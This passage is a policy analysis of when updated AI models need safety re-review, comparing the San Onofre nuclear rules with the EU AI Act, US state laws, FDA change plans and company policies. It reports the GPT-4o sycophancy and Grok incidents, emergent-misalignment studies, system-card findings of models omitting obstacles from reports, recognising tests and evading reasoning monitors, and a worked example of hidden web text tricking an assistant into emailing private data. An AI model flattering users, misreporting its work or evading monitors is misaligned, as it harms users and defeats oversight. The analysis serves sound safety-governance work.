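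The requirement to preserve safety margins would have given Edison another chance to notice the problem, because the company would have had to explain in writing why the margin against vibration was sufficient. The unusually high void fraction might then have raised doubts. But Edison could have cited the low stability ratios in the design calculations as evidence of a comfortable margin, and without clearer criteria a reviewer would have had little basis for disagreeing.

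### Whether the validation program would have exposed FIT-III

Edison could have left FIT-III out of a validation program, because the program would be voluntary and the owner would choose which models it covered. An owner would include a model mainly to gain the freedom to change a method described in the safety analysis report, and San Onofre's report did not describe how engineers calculated the flow around the tubes. Edison would have had more reason to include ABAQUS, the stress analysis software at the center of the later dispute, but ABAQUS had no part in the wear.

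The committee recommended that the NRC's guidance define "modeling and simulation" to include calculations of how components perform. This would make it clearer that an owner could include a program like FIT-III, but would not require the owner to do so.

If Edison had included FIT-III, the checks might well have exposed the error. The proposed regulation requires an owner to identify a model's key assumptions and limitations and to consider whether it suits the intended use. A careful reviewer would have had to ask whether Mitsubishi had correctly adjusted the flow speeds for San Onofre's tube arrangement, and whether its multiplier of 1.5 was really a safety margin.

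A comparison with ATHOS would also have revealed the problem, but the regulation would not require that comparison. An owner satisfied with Mitsubishi's earlier comparison with French test data could have recorded the validation as complete, especially if nobody asked how closely the tests resembled San Onofre's generators.

The result would also have depended on the risk level. A tube rupture is a serious accident, which is a reason for rating FIT-III high-risk and sending it to the NRC. But the rating also depends on how likely the model is to be wrong, and Edison accepted FIT-III's results despite repeated questions from its own staff. With a low rating, Edison could have confirmed the checks through its own quality assurance procedures, which had already failed to find the error. A medium rating might have brought in an outside organization, but outside consultants had already raised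 concerns about FIT-III during the design without changing the outcome.

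## When laws and AI companies require an updated model to be reviewed again

As of December 2026, a company that updates an AI model may have to follow EU law, US state law and its own safety policy. If the model is part of a medical device, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may also have to review the update. The EU and state rules for general-purpose models do not require government approval before an update is released, and they mostly leave the company to decide whether the update is large enough to trigger their requirements. The FDA's system is closer to 10 CFR 50.59, because a maker whose update crosses the agency's threshold must wait for authorization.

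### "Substantial modification" in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Before selling one, the provider (usually the company that developed it) must complete a conformity assessment showing that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, data, human oversight and security. The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification".

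A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) interpret this to mean that after such a change, the law no longer treats the system as the one the provider assessed.

Article 43 explicitly exempts planned changes to systems that keep learning after release. The provider must have settled the changes at the time of the original assessment, and its technical documentation must describe them and explain how the system will continue to comply.

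Suppose a company sells a hiring tool built on another developer's language model. The company planned from the start to retrain the tool every month on new applications and documented the accuracy it would maintain. Retraining within that plan does not trigger a new assessment. If the developer replaces the language model with a version the plan did not cover, the company has to work out whether the tool still meets the requirements. An employer that substantially modifies the tool takes on the company's legal duties as provider.

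For most high-risk uses, the provider carries out the assessment itself and keeps documentation that national authorities can ask to see. Some systems, including certain biometric ones, need a certificate from an outside body. The provider must then submit to that body any planned change that could affect the system's compliance or intended purpose.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems such as hiring software, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. The Act already defines a substantial modification, but most providers do not yet have to apply that definition.

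Even then, many updates will not trigger a new assessment. For example, retraining might make a tool less accurate for one group of people while its overall performance stays within the assessed limits. Ferrario and Hatherley propose a second, lower threshold at which the provider would have to tell users about a change. They would not require notice of every update, because that would give users more information than they could use.

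### The Commission's compute threshold

The Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. These duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies another developer's model becomes the legally responsible provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The Commission calls this criterion "indicative", so it is not an absolute limit.

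Suppose the original developer used 3 × 10²⁵ operations, or individual calculations, to train a model. A company that modifies the model becomes a provider if it uses more than 10²⁵ operations to do so. A fine-tuning run of 10²² operations would be a thousandth of that amount. If the company cannot find out how much computing the original developer used, it can use a fixed threshold instead, which for the most powerful models is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

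The company makes this calculation itself. If it becomes a provider, it must document its modification for the authorities and for businesses that build on the model. For the most powerful models, it must also notify the Commission, assess serious risks and reduce them.

The one-third test does not apply when a developer updates its own model. The guidelines treat later training by the original developer as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the developer's existing duties continue. The test also does not count added tools or instructions, because they involve no training.

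### Updating a model report under the EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives more specific rules for a developer's own updates. It is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. The code's safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

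Before releasing such a model, the developer writes a Model Report explaining why its risks are acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this reasoning. The code gives these examples:

- The model's capabilities have changed materially or are about to, perhaps because of further training, new tools or more computing power for each answer.
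- People are using the model, or companies are building it into products, in materially different ways.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- New evidence or better test methods suggest that the earlier assessment was inaccurate.

If a deliberate change to the model triggers a new assessment and report, the developer must finish both before releasing the change. The developer sends the report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, but does not have to wait for the office's approval. The public may see only a summary.

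A developer must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, even if no other condition applies. It can skip the update if the model has not changed or if it will release a more capable model within a month.

The code also exempts developers from hiring outside evaluators for a new model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already fully assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant capability tests, and the developer must know of no other difference that would increase the risk.

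### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications.

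An update can therefore bring a model under the law. If a developer trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and later adds 3 × 10²⁵, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ exceeds the threshold.

The law lets a developer with annual revenue above $500 million decide which modifications are substantial, but it must explain in a published safety framework how it decides. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation if the developer breaks its own framework.

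In the transparency report, these large developers must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results, and describe the role of any outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report, which is public but doesn't need a state agency's approval.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after the legislature's leaders agreed to amendments, which became law in March 2026. The amendments replaced the prohibition with transparency rules based on California's, including the requirements that apply when a developer substantially modifies a model. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee large developers.

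### Changes the FDA approves in advance

The FDA already lets medical device makers decide for themselves whether many changes need a new application. For a device cleared as equivalent to one already on the market, the maker must apply again if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or significantly alters the intended use. If the maker decides it does not need to apply, it records its reasons.

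In December 2022, Congress gave device makers another option, the predetermined change control plan. The maker submits a list of future changes with its application, and the FDA reviews both together. If the agency authorizes the plan, the maker can later make those changes without applying again.

FDA guidance from December 2024 says that a plan for AI software should have three parts:

1. A description of the planned changes.
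2. A protocol that explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release the update, including the pass marks.
3. An assessment of each change's benefits and risks, alone and in combination with the others.

If an update is not in the plan, or fails one of its tests, the maker has to go back to the ordinary rules.

Suppose the FDA has authorized software that looks for collapsed lungs in adults' chest X-rays. The plan allows the maker to retrain it on images from more hospitals. Each new version must pass a test on 1,000 adult X-rays, 400 of which show a collapsed lung. It must detect at least 90 percent of the collapsed lungs and correctly clear at least 85 percent of the other 600 images. It also must not score more than two percentage points below the current version on either measure.

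| Version | Collapsed lungs detected | Other images cleared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 364 of 400 (91%) | 522 of 600 (87%) | In use |
| Update A | 372 of 400 (93%) | 516 of 600 (86%) | The maker can release it |
| Update B | 384 of 400 (96%) | 504 of 600 (84%) | Fails the plan's test |
| Update C, which adds children's X-rays | Not relevant | Not relevant | Outside the plan |

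Update B detects 20 more collapsed lungs than the current version but raises false alarms from 78 to 96. Under the plan, the maker cannot decide alone that this is a good trade. Update C needs a new application however well it performs, because the FDA authorized the software only for adults. The fixed minimums of 90 and 85 percent also prevent a series of small losses from adding up.

The example depends on an independent test. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) recommend comparing a changed system with the version it would replace, using cases that played no part in the changed system's development. The test would no longer be independent if the maker adjusted Update B after seeing the results and then tested it again on the same X-rays.

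The maker also has to score each version the same way. Developers of software that writes medical notes, for instance, may use another AI model to grade the results. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit in which changing the grading model's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3 percent to 79 percent. A maker that changes the grader between versions could mistake such a shift for a change in the product.

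A retraining method approved in advance can still produce a model that fails. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) repeatedly trained a model to detect false answers, changing only the random seed, a number that controls chance elements of training. About one run in five fell below the required score, and several did little better than guessing. The maker in the example therefore has to test each retrained version, as the plan requires.

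### Triggers in company policies

The leading AI companies also have policies on when to assess a model for severe risks. Early versions of three of these policies set numerical triggers based on "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods. All three companies later dropped those numbers.

| Company | Earlier numerical trigger | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
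| Anthropic | A fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements | A significantly more capable model, plus a risk report every three to six months (February 2026) |
| OpenAI | Every doubling of effective compute | A new frontier model, or a significant change in deployment that makes the existing reports no longer reasonably applicable (April 2025) |
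| Google DeepMind | A sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of progress in fine-tuning | Meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance (September 2025) |

Under OpenAI's policy, releasing a model's weights publicly or letting customers fine-tune the model can require a new assessment, even if OpenAI has not retrained it. The policy also covers smaller updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable.

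Each company compares its assessment results with capability thresholds. OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels" and runs tests meant to show when a model is approaching one. Anthropic's first biological and chemical threshold, CB-1, covers a model that could help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. Its second, CB-2, covers a model that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

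In each case, the company decides whether its own model has reached a threshold, and it can revise the thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists changes to two of its thresholds, one on the automation of AI research and the other on new biological and chemical weapons.

Reviews can also begin before a public release. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company added an evaluation of alignment (whether a model acts as its developer intends) that can block a model from internal use. Anthropic also reviews models before deploying them internally.

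### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on November 17, 2026, 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. It published a full system card for the pair. It had documented GPT-6.1 Terra, released in October, in an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes new assessments of biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities, rather than simply reusing the earlier ratings. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the same rating it had given GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra also became the first model OpenAI had released to reach High for AI self-improvement, while Sol stayed below that level.

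OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra as the baseline for many of the new results. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the card, lists the main differences that the company reported:

- On most alignment tests, both new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, but they were more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work.
- Both had become less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests they would refuse.
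- GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing that it was being tested.
- In some tests, it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

Mowshowitz argues that similar alignment scores are not reassuring, because tests become less reliable as models get better at recognizing them. An updated model can match its predecessor's score even if it would behave worse outside the test.

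SecureBio, which studies biological risks, also tested the model before release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a problem that SecureBio could have missed by relying on earlier results. One of its tests measures whether a model will help someone evade the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Earlier OpenAI models had refused every request in this test, even with the separate biology filters turned off, but an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1 percent.

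SecureBio received access on October 26 and reported its preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI supplied updated variants on November 6, and the one without filters refused every request. SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the release. The variants with full safeguards had refused every request throughout, so the filters would have blocked these requests from ordinary users. But jailbreaks can get around filters, and OpenAI can turn them off for trusted customers.

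The model's underlying biological abilities had changed much less. It scored about 61 percent on a test of practical virology knowledge, roughly three points higher than GPT-6 Astra, but did worse on two other biology tests. A review trigger based only on dangerous capabilities might not have led anyone to repeat the refusal test.

OpenAI mainly carried over its approach, using the same risk categories and comparing the new model with its previous one. It had been more explicit about this in December 2025, when its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* described the safety measures for GPT-5.2 as "largely the same" as those for the two previous models.

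### Claude Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, which was 69 days after Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is available to everyone, while organizations must apply to use Mythos, which has looser restrictions on biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic can therefore use one set of capability tests for both, but has to check their safeguards separately.

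Anthropic published a new system card for the pair. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports new results on biological risk, cybersecurity, safeguards and alignment, as well as tests by outside organizations, including METR, which evaluates AI capabilities.

In one new biology exercise, teams worked on difficult research problems with help from Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached the CB-2 threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, but wanted the company to explain what result would have crossed it.

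He disagreed with Anthropic's decision that the model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. METR had recently estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The disagreement shows that the company and an informed critic can reach different conclusions from the same kind of evidence, though it does not prove that Anthropic applied its policy incorrectly.

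Anthropic carried over more of its alignment assessment, which it presented as a set of changes to an earlier one, as it had for Fable 5.1 in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes how that model affected the conclusions of the company's August risk report. Anthropic also kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5.

In its August report, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because a series of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain about how its models behave. A new assessment can therefore change a risk rating because of what a company has learned, even when the model has not changed.

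### The triggers compared

The table groups the main triggers by type. The "substantially modified" test in California and New York could fall under any of the first three types, because each large developer writes its own definition.

| Type of trigger | Where it applies | What sets it off | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | European Commission guidelines | An outside company uses more than a third of the original training compute | The company takes on a provider's duties for the modified model |
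| Compute | California, and New York from 2027 | Total training passes 10²⁶ operations | The model comes under the state's transparency law |
| Measured capability | EU code of practice | Capabilities change materially | The developer updates its report to the AI Office, before release if it made the change deliberately |
| Measured capability | Anthropic and Google DeepMind policies | The model becomes significantly or materially more capable | The company assesses the model against its own thresholds |
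| Intended use | EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | An unplanned change alters the intended purpose | The provider repeats the conformity assessment |
| Intended use | FDA | The intended use changes significantly | The maker applies to the FDA before release |
| Planned change | EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | An update goes beyond the documented plan and affects compliance | The provider repeats the conformity assessment |
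| Planned change | FDA change control plans | An update is outside the plan or fails its tests | The maker returns to the ordinary FDA rules |
| Elapsed time | EU code of practice | Six months pass, with some exceptions | The developer updates its report on its most capable models |
| Elapsed time | Anthropic policy | Three to six months pass | Anthropic publishes a new risk report |

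## What should trigger re-review of an updated AI model

A trigger for re-review has to catch the updates that turn out badly, but developers often can't predict which ones will. In 2025 OpenAI and xAI each released a change that seemed minor, then reversed it within days because of how their chatbots behaved. Researchers have found that a little further training on one task can change a model's behavior on unrelated tasks. Together with San Onofre, these cases suggest that developers should screen every update with a fixed set of tests. They could then reserve full re-review for updates that fail a test, change what the system can do or leave testers with unresolved doubts.

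### GPT-4o, April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal (a score that steers training) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Three days earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI had explained only that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

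OpenAI's automated tests had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released the update. Its release process included no specific test for sycophancy. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the model's instructions to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

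Edison had also combined changes that each looked like an improvement and accepted reassuring calculations despite its staff's doubts. In both cases, the reassuring figures did not measure what went wrong.

OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle. Afterward it concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". It promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a release, even when the only evidence was its testers' judgment.

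### Grok, July 2025

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI that answers posts on the social network X. Over the July 4 weekend, xAI changed Grok's public instructions so that it would not shy away from "politically incorrect" claims, according to Czopek (2025) in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*. xAI also told Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*.

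Late on July 7, xAI updated code that prepared posts for Grok to answer. The update accidentally added old instructions telling the chatbot to be blunt, not to fear offending people, and to match the tone of the post it was answering. On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. xAI disabled Grok on X after about 16 hours and blamed the code update in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

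Czopek points instead to the deliberate change made over the weekend. An accident was the less embarrassing explanation for xAI, but the company also said its experiments had traced the behavior to particular lines in the old instructions. On either account, a few sentences of instructions were enough to cause the behavior, and xAI said the underlying language model was not involved.

xAI said it normally tests both the language model and the complete chatbot, including its instructions, before a release. Such tests can miss a problem if engineers change the code that assembles the instructions and nobody counts this as a change to the chatbot. The company later added further checks before release.

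### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't warn about it. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time, as expected. It also gave harmful answers to ordinary questions, such as suggesting a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband.

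After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions unrelated to programming, while the original model gave none. The rate for GPT-4.1, a newer model, was about 50 percent. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. In their tests, it did not appear after training on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the users in the examples had asked for insecure code, for instance for teaching. They suggest that the model learned from the apparent intent behind the code as well as from the code itself.

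Later studies disagree about how common the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models. They also point out that the original 20 percent rate came from questions chosen because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions the researchers fixed in advance, the rate was 6 percent.

Schreiber and Goldstein think developers can usually avoid misalignment by ending training sooner. In five of the seven affected training runs, stopping before misalignment appeared would have kept at least 90 percent of the new skill. Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would work, because in the model they studied, coding skill kept improving after misalignment began. Even if early stopping works, a developer has to test for misalignment during training to know when to stop.

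The standard tests can also miss the effect. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary, helpful conversations. Even when 90 percent of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4 percent of the time. When the researchers told it to format its answers like computer code, the rate was 25 percent. Further training on 10,000 helpful conversations did not remove this hidden effect.

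In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest was normal recipes without fish. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7 percent of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, but never to one who was bored on a road trip.

A single overall score can hide changes too. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026) trained eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behavior. Among pairs of trained models with identical scores on the usual questions, 68 percent differed substantially on at least one behavior. The two newest models were the least affected by the training, and one barely changed. The researchers suspect their training method reached only part of that model, so its result may not mean newer models are safer.

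Small details of the training data can matter as well. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes an experiment in which a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once. This effect depended largely on the length of the answers in the training data. The result makes emergent misalignment look more fragile than the first reports implied, but also makes the effects of training harder to predict.

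A model can also become broadly misaligned without any further training. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues caused broad misalignment in four families of models by putting narrow examples in the prompt.

### How well developers can predict side effects

In a survey described in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, experts failed to predict emergent misalignment. The researchers had registered the survey in advance, so they could not adjust the questions to fit the result.

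Prediction has since improved. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity before training could help predict its alignment scores afterward. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) could largely forecast the side effects of steering, which alters a model's internal activity directly without retraining it, across 67 behaviors in three open models.

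The size of an effect is still difficult to estimate. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) tried to predict unintended behavior from the training data alone. Simple checks of keywords and meaning found no risk. In one test, a new method correctly predicted that the behavior would increase, but it forecast a rate of 23.2 percent and the actual rate was 63.4 percent. A developer relying on such a forecast would know to test the model but could badly underestimate the problem.

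### The eight criteria as questions about an AI update

No published work appears to compare AI updates with San Onofre. The closest proposal is probably in Caputo's *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which would require government agencies that use AI to make decisions to give notice of a "material model change" and explain its expected effect. That proposal builds on administrative law rather than nuclear regulation. The translated criteria, the comparison of triggers and the screening form below are therefore inferences from the cases, and no regulator or AI company has adopted them.

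| | 10 CFR 50.59 asks whether a change would... | For an AI update, the developer could ask... |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | make a known accident more frequent | Will a harm covered in the safety assessment happen more often? |
| 2 | make a malfunction more likely | Is a safeguard, such as a refusal or a filter, more likely to fail? |
| 3 | worsen the consequences of a known accident | Could a covered harm do more damage, for example because the model can now use tools? |
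| 4 | worsen the consequences of a malfunction | Could more damage follow if a safeguard fails? |
| 5 | create a different type of accident | Could the update cause a kind of harm the assessment did not consider? |
| 6 | create a malfunction with a different result | Could a safeguard fail with a result the assessment did not consider? |
| 7 | alter a design limit for a barrier | Does the update change a fixed limit, such as the score at which a filter blocks a request? |
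| 8 | depart from an established method of evaluation | Has the developer changed the tests, or the way it scores them? |

These questions would have helped in the three AI cases only if someone had tested the right behavior. OpenAI could have answered "yes" to question 1 or 5 if it had measured flattery, and so could xAI if it had tested Grok with the old instructions attached.

The nuclear rule fits AI models least well where it relies on the safety analysis report. The nearest equivalent, a system card, mainly reports test results for one version of a model. It may not state which safeguard the developer relies on to prevent which harm, so a reviewer may have no clear baseline for judging an update. Caputo proposes a fuller record for government AI, with the system's purpose, data, test results, monitoring plan and a log of every change.

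An engineer can trace which plant systems a new pump affects, but an AI model isn't divided into parts with separate jobs, so further training can alter any of its behaviors. It is safest to assume that any training could have adverse effects until tests suggest otherwise.

The numerical limits also transfer poorly to AI models. Nuclear engineers have decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail, but AI developers have few such figures. The ones they have depend heavily on which questions they ask, as the gap between 6 and 20 percent shows.

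Measuring rare failures also requires many answers. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts. A developer would need about 23,500 answers from each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that an update had doubled this rate, assuming independent answers and the usual 5 percent significance level. Detecting a 10 percent increase, which is the nuclear guide's limit for increases in accident frequency, would require about 1.65 million answers from each version.

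But AI developers can test a finished model thousands of times before release, whereas Edison could not try out its steam generators at full power before installing them. Developers can also usually go back to the old version within a day. Screening of AI updates can therefore rely more on tests and less on predictions.

### Comparing possible triggers

The table considers whether each trigger would have called for a re-review before release. For San Onofre, it uses the nearest equivalent.

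| Trigger | GPT-4o | Grok | Insecure code experiment | San Onofre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large amount of training compute | Probably not | No, xAI blamed instructions | No, 6,000 examples are very few | No equivalent |
| Higher capability scores | Probably not | No | Probably not | No, the plant's power stayed the same |
| Type of change, such as any new training or instructions | Yes | Yes, if the list included code that assembles the instructions | Yes | Yes, as a new design of a major component |
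| A changed evaluation method | No | No | No | Yes, but for the stress calculations, which did not cause the wear |
| New tools or users | Possibly, as more people sought personal advice | No | No | No |
| Accumulated small changes | Yes, if OpenAI had to assess them together | Possibly, with two changes in a few days | No | Yes, if Edison had to assess them together |
| Results outside past experience | Possibly, if testers' doubts counted | Only if xAI had tested the full system | Yes, if someone tested unrelated behavior | Yes, because of the high void fraction |

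Only a trigger based on the type of change covers all four cases, because it covers almost every change. That breadth would make it a poor trigger for full re-review but a good one for a set of automatic tests.

Triggers based on compute and capability scores do worst in these four cases, but the cases are not a fair test of them. These triggers are mainly meant to catch models that have gained dangerous abilities, such as finding ways to break into computers, and none of the cases involved that. A developer that dropped them could miss a problem much more serious than flattery.

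The trigger for results outside past experience is much narrower than the one for type of change. It fits San Onofre well because the joint design team already knew that the void fraction was higher than in Mitsubishi's earlier generators. For AI, the trigger works only if the developer tests widely enough to notice something unusual. Some testers thought GPT-4o felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave their impressions too little weight.

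A change in evaluation method should also trigger re-review, because the other triggers depend on comparing one version with another. If the developer updates the product and also replaces the tests or the model that grades them, it may not be able to tell whether the product has changed. This trigger would not have caught any of the AI cases.

In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) describes how two sound studies can fail to support a combined conclusion if they examined different systems, users or conditions. For instance, vendors advertised legal research tools as free of invented answers, citing how the tools worked, but a later test found such errors in more than 17 percent of queries. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robotics, similarly warns against assuming that evidence about one configuration remains valid after a material change.

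All four cases were also failures, so the table shows what a trigger might have caught but not how many harmless updates it would have delayed. Dozens of plants replaced their steam generators without similar damage, and AI companies release many updates that cause no obvious problems.

### A worked screening form

A fictional company offers an assistant that answers questions and searches the web. The company plans an update that will train the model on 20,000 conversations that users rated highly and let the assistant send email from the user's account. It also wants to use a new AI model to grade its safety tests.

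The form begins by asking what the existing safety assessment relies on, and whether each change could make that worse.

| Change | What the assessment relies on | Could the change make it worse? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | The assistant refuses dangerous requests and corrects users' mistakes | Yes, because users may reward answers that please them | Needs an evaluation |
| Email tool | The assistant cannot act outside the conversation | Yes, because now it can | Needs an evaluation |
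| New grading model | The company scores every version in the same way | Yes, because it may count fewer failures | Needs an evaluation |

A new color for the "send" button would screen out at this stage. A reworded instruction would still have to pass the automatic tests, after which the company could release it.

The company then runs the old and new versions on the same 24,000 dangerous requests. The old version fails to refuse 24 of them. The new version fails to refuse 60 according to the old grading model, but 31 according to the new one. A separate filter catches nearly all of these answers.

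The company also tests whether the assistant gives in when users insist on something false. The old version did so in 160 of 2,000 cases and the new one in 180, a difference that chance could easily explain. But two of the six people who tried the new version say it agrees too readily.

| | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Will a covered harm happen more often? | Unclear. One dangerous answer got past the filter before and two do now, which is too few to judge |
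| 2 | Is a safeguard more likely to fail? | Yes. Failures to refuse have more than doubled |
| 3 | Could a covered harm do more damage? | Yes. The assistant could send a fraudulent message as well as write one |
| 4 | Could more damage follow if a safeguard fails? | Yes, for the same reason |
| 5 | Could there be a new kind of harm? | Yes. Hidden text on a web page might trick the assistant into emailing private data to a stranger |
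| 6 | Could a safeguard fail with a new result? | Yes. A failure could now affect people outside the conversation |
| 7 | Has a fixed limit changed? | No. The filter's settings are the same |
| 8 | Has the method of evaluation changed? | Yes. The new grading model makes the update look safer |
| 9 | Do any testers or engineers have unresolved doubts? | Yes. Two testers think the assistant agrees too readily |

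Question 9 comes from the GPT-4o case and from the doubts Edison's staff had about the FIT-III program. It has no equivalent in 10 CFR 50.59.

The update needs a full re-review by people who did not build it. The company could instead set aside the email tool and the new grading model and improve the training. If failures to refuse then fell to 27 and the testers withdrew their concerns, the company could release the retrained model after screening alone. It would hold back the email tool until that had its own re-review.

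The form compares each version with the last one that had a full re-review, not with the version just before it. Otherwise, four updates that each raised failures by a quarter would take the number from 24 to about 59 without any single update doubling it. The nuclear rule lets small increases add up in this way.

### Four approaches to review

The evidence on unintended effects best supports **reviewing every update**. Deciding that an update is too small to review requires predicting its effects, and predictions about AI models are often wrong. Caputo objects that full process for every minor adjustment "would freeze AI deployment". This objection is persuasive against outside expert reviews that take weeks, but much less so against automatic tests that run overnight.

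**Reviewing by exception** is the approach of 10 CFR 50.59. Caputo also favors it and suggests four signs that a change is material:

- It alters outcomes, such as the share of benefit claims an agency approves, by more than an amount set in advance.
- It alters which facts the system relies on. Engineers could check this by running the same cases before and after the update and comparing the model's internal activity.
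- It affects some groups of people differently from others.
- It replaces the system's basic structure.

This approach directs expert attention to the updates most likely to need it. Its weakness is that the developer makes the initial screening decision with little outside scrutiny. At San Onofre, Edison screened out the physical redesign and so never evaluated it against the eight criteria.

**Approving a plan in advance** suits routine changes with measurable results, such as monthly retraining on new data. Ferrario and Hatherley suggest scoring a system on several measures, such as accuracy and security, and grouping the scores into a few levels. A small change within a level would not need escalation, but a drop to a lower level would. However, the planned tests can cover only problems that people thought of beforehand. The GPT-4o update might well have passed such a plan, since OpenAI's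 planned tests did not include sycophancy.

Monitoring after release can find problems that no test anticipated. OpenAI recognized its mistake within about three days, and xAI disabled Grok on X within a day. Reversing an update quickly limits the harm, but it can't undo the effects of advice that someone has already followed or of an email the assistant has already sent. A developer that has published a model's weights also can't recall every copy.

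Keeping a model unchanged has risks too. Ferrario and Hatherley argue against halting updates because a system becomes less suited to its task as the world around it changes. An old version can also have security flaws that need fixing.

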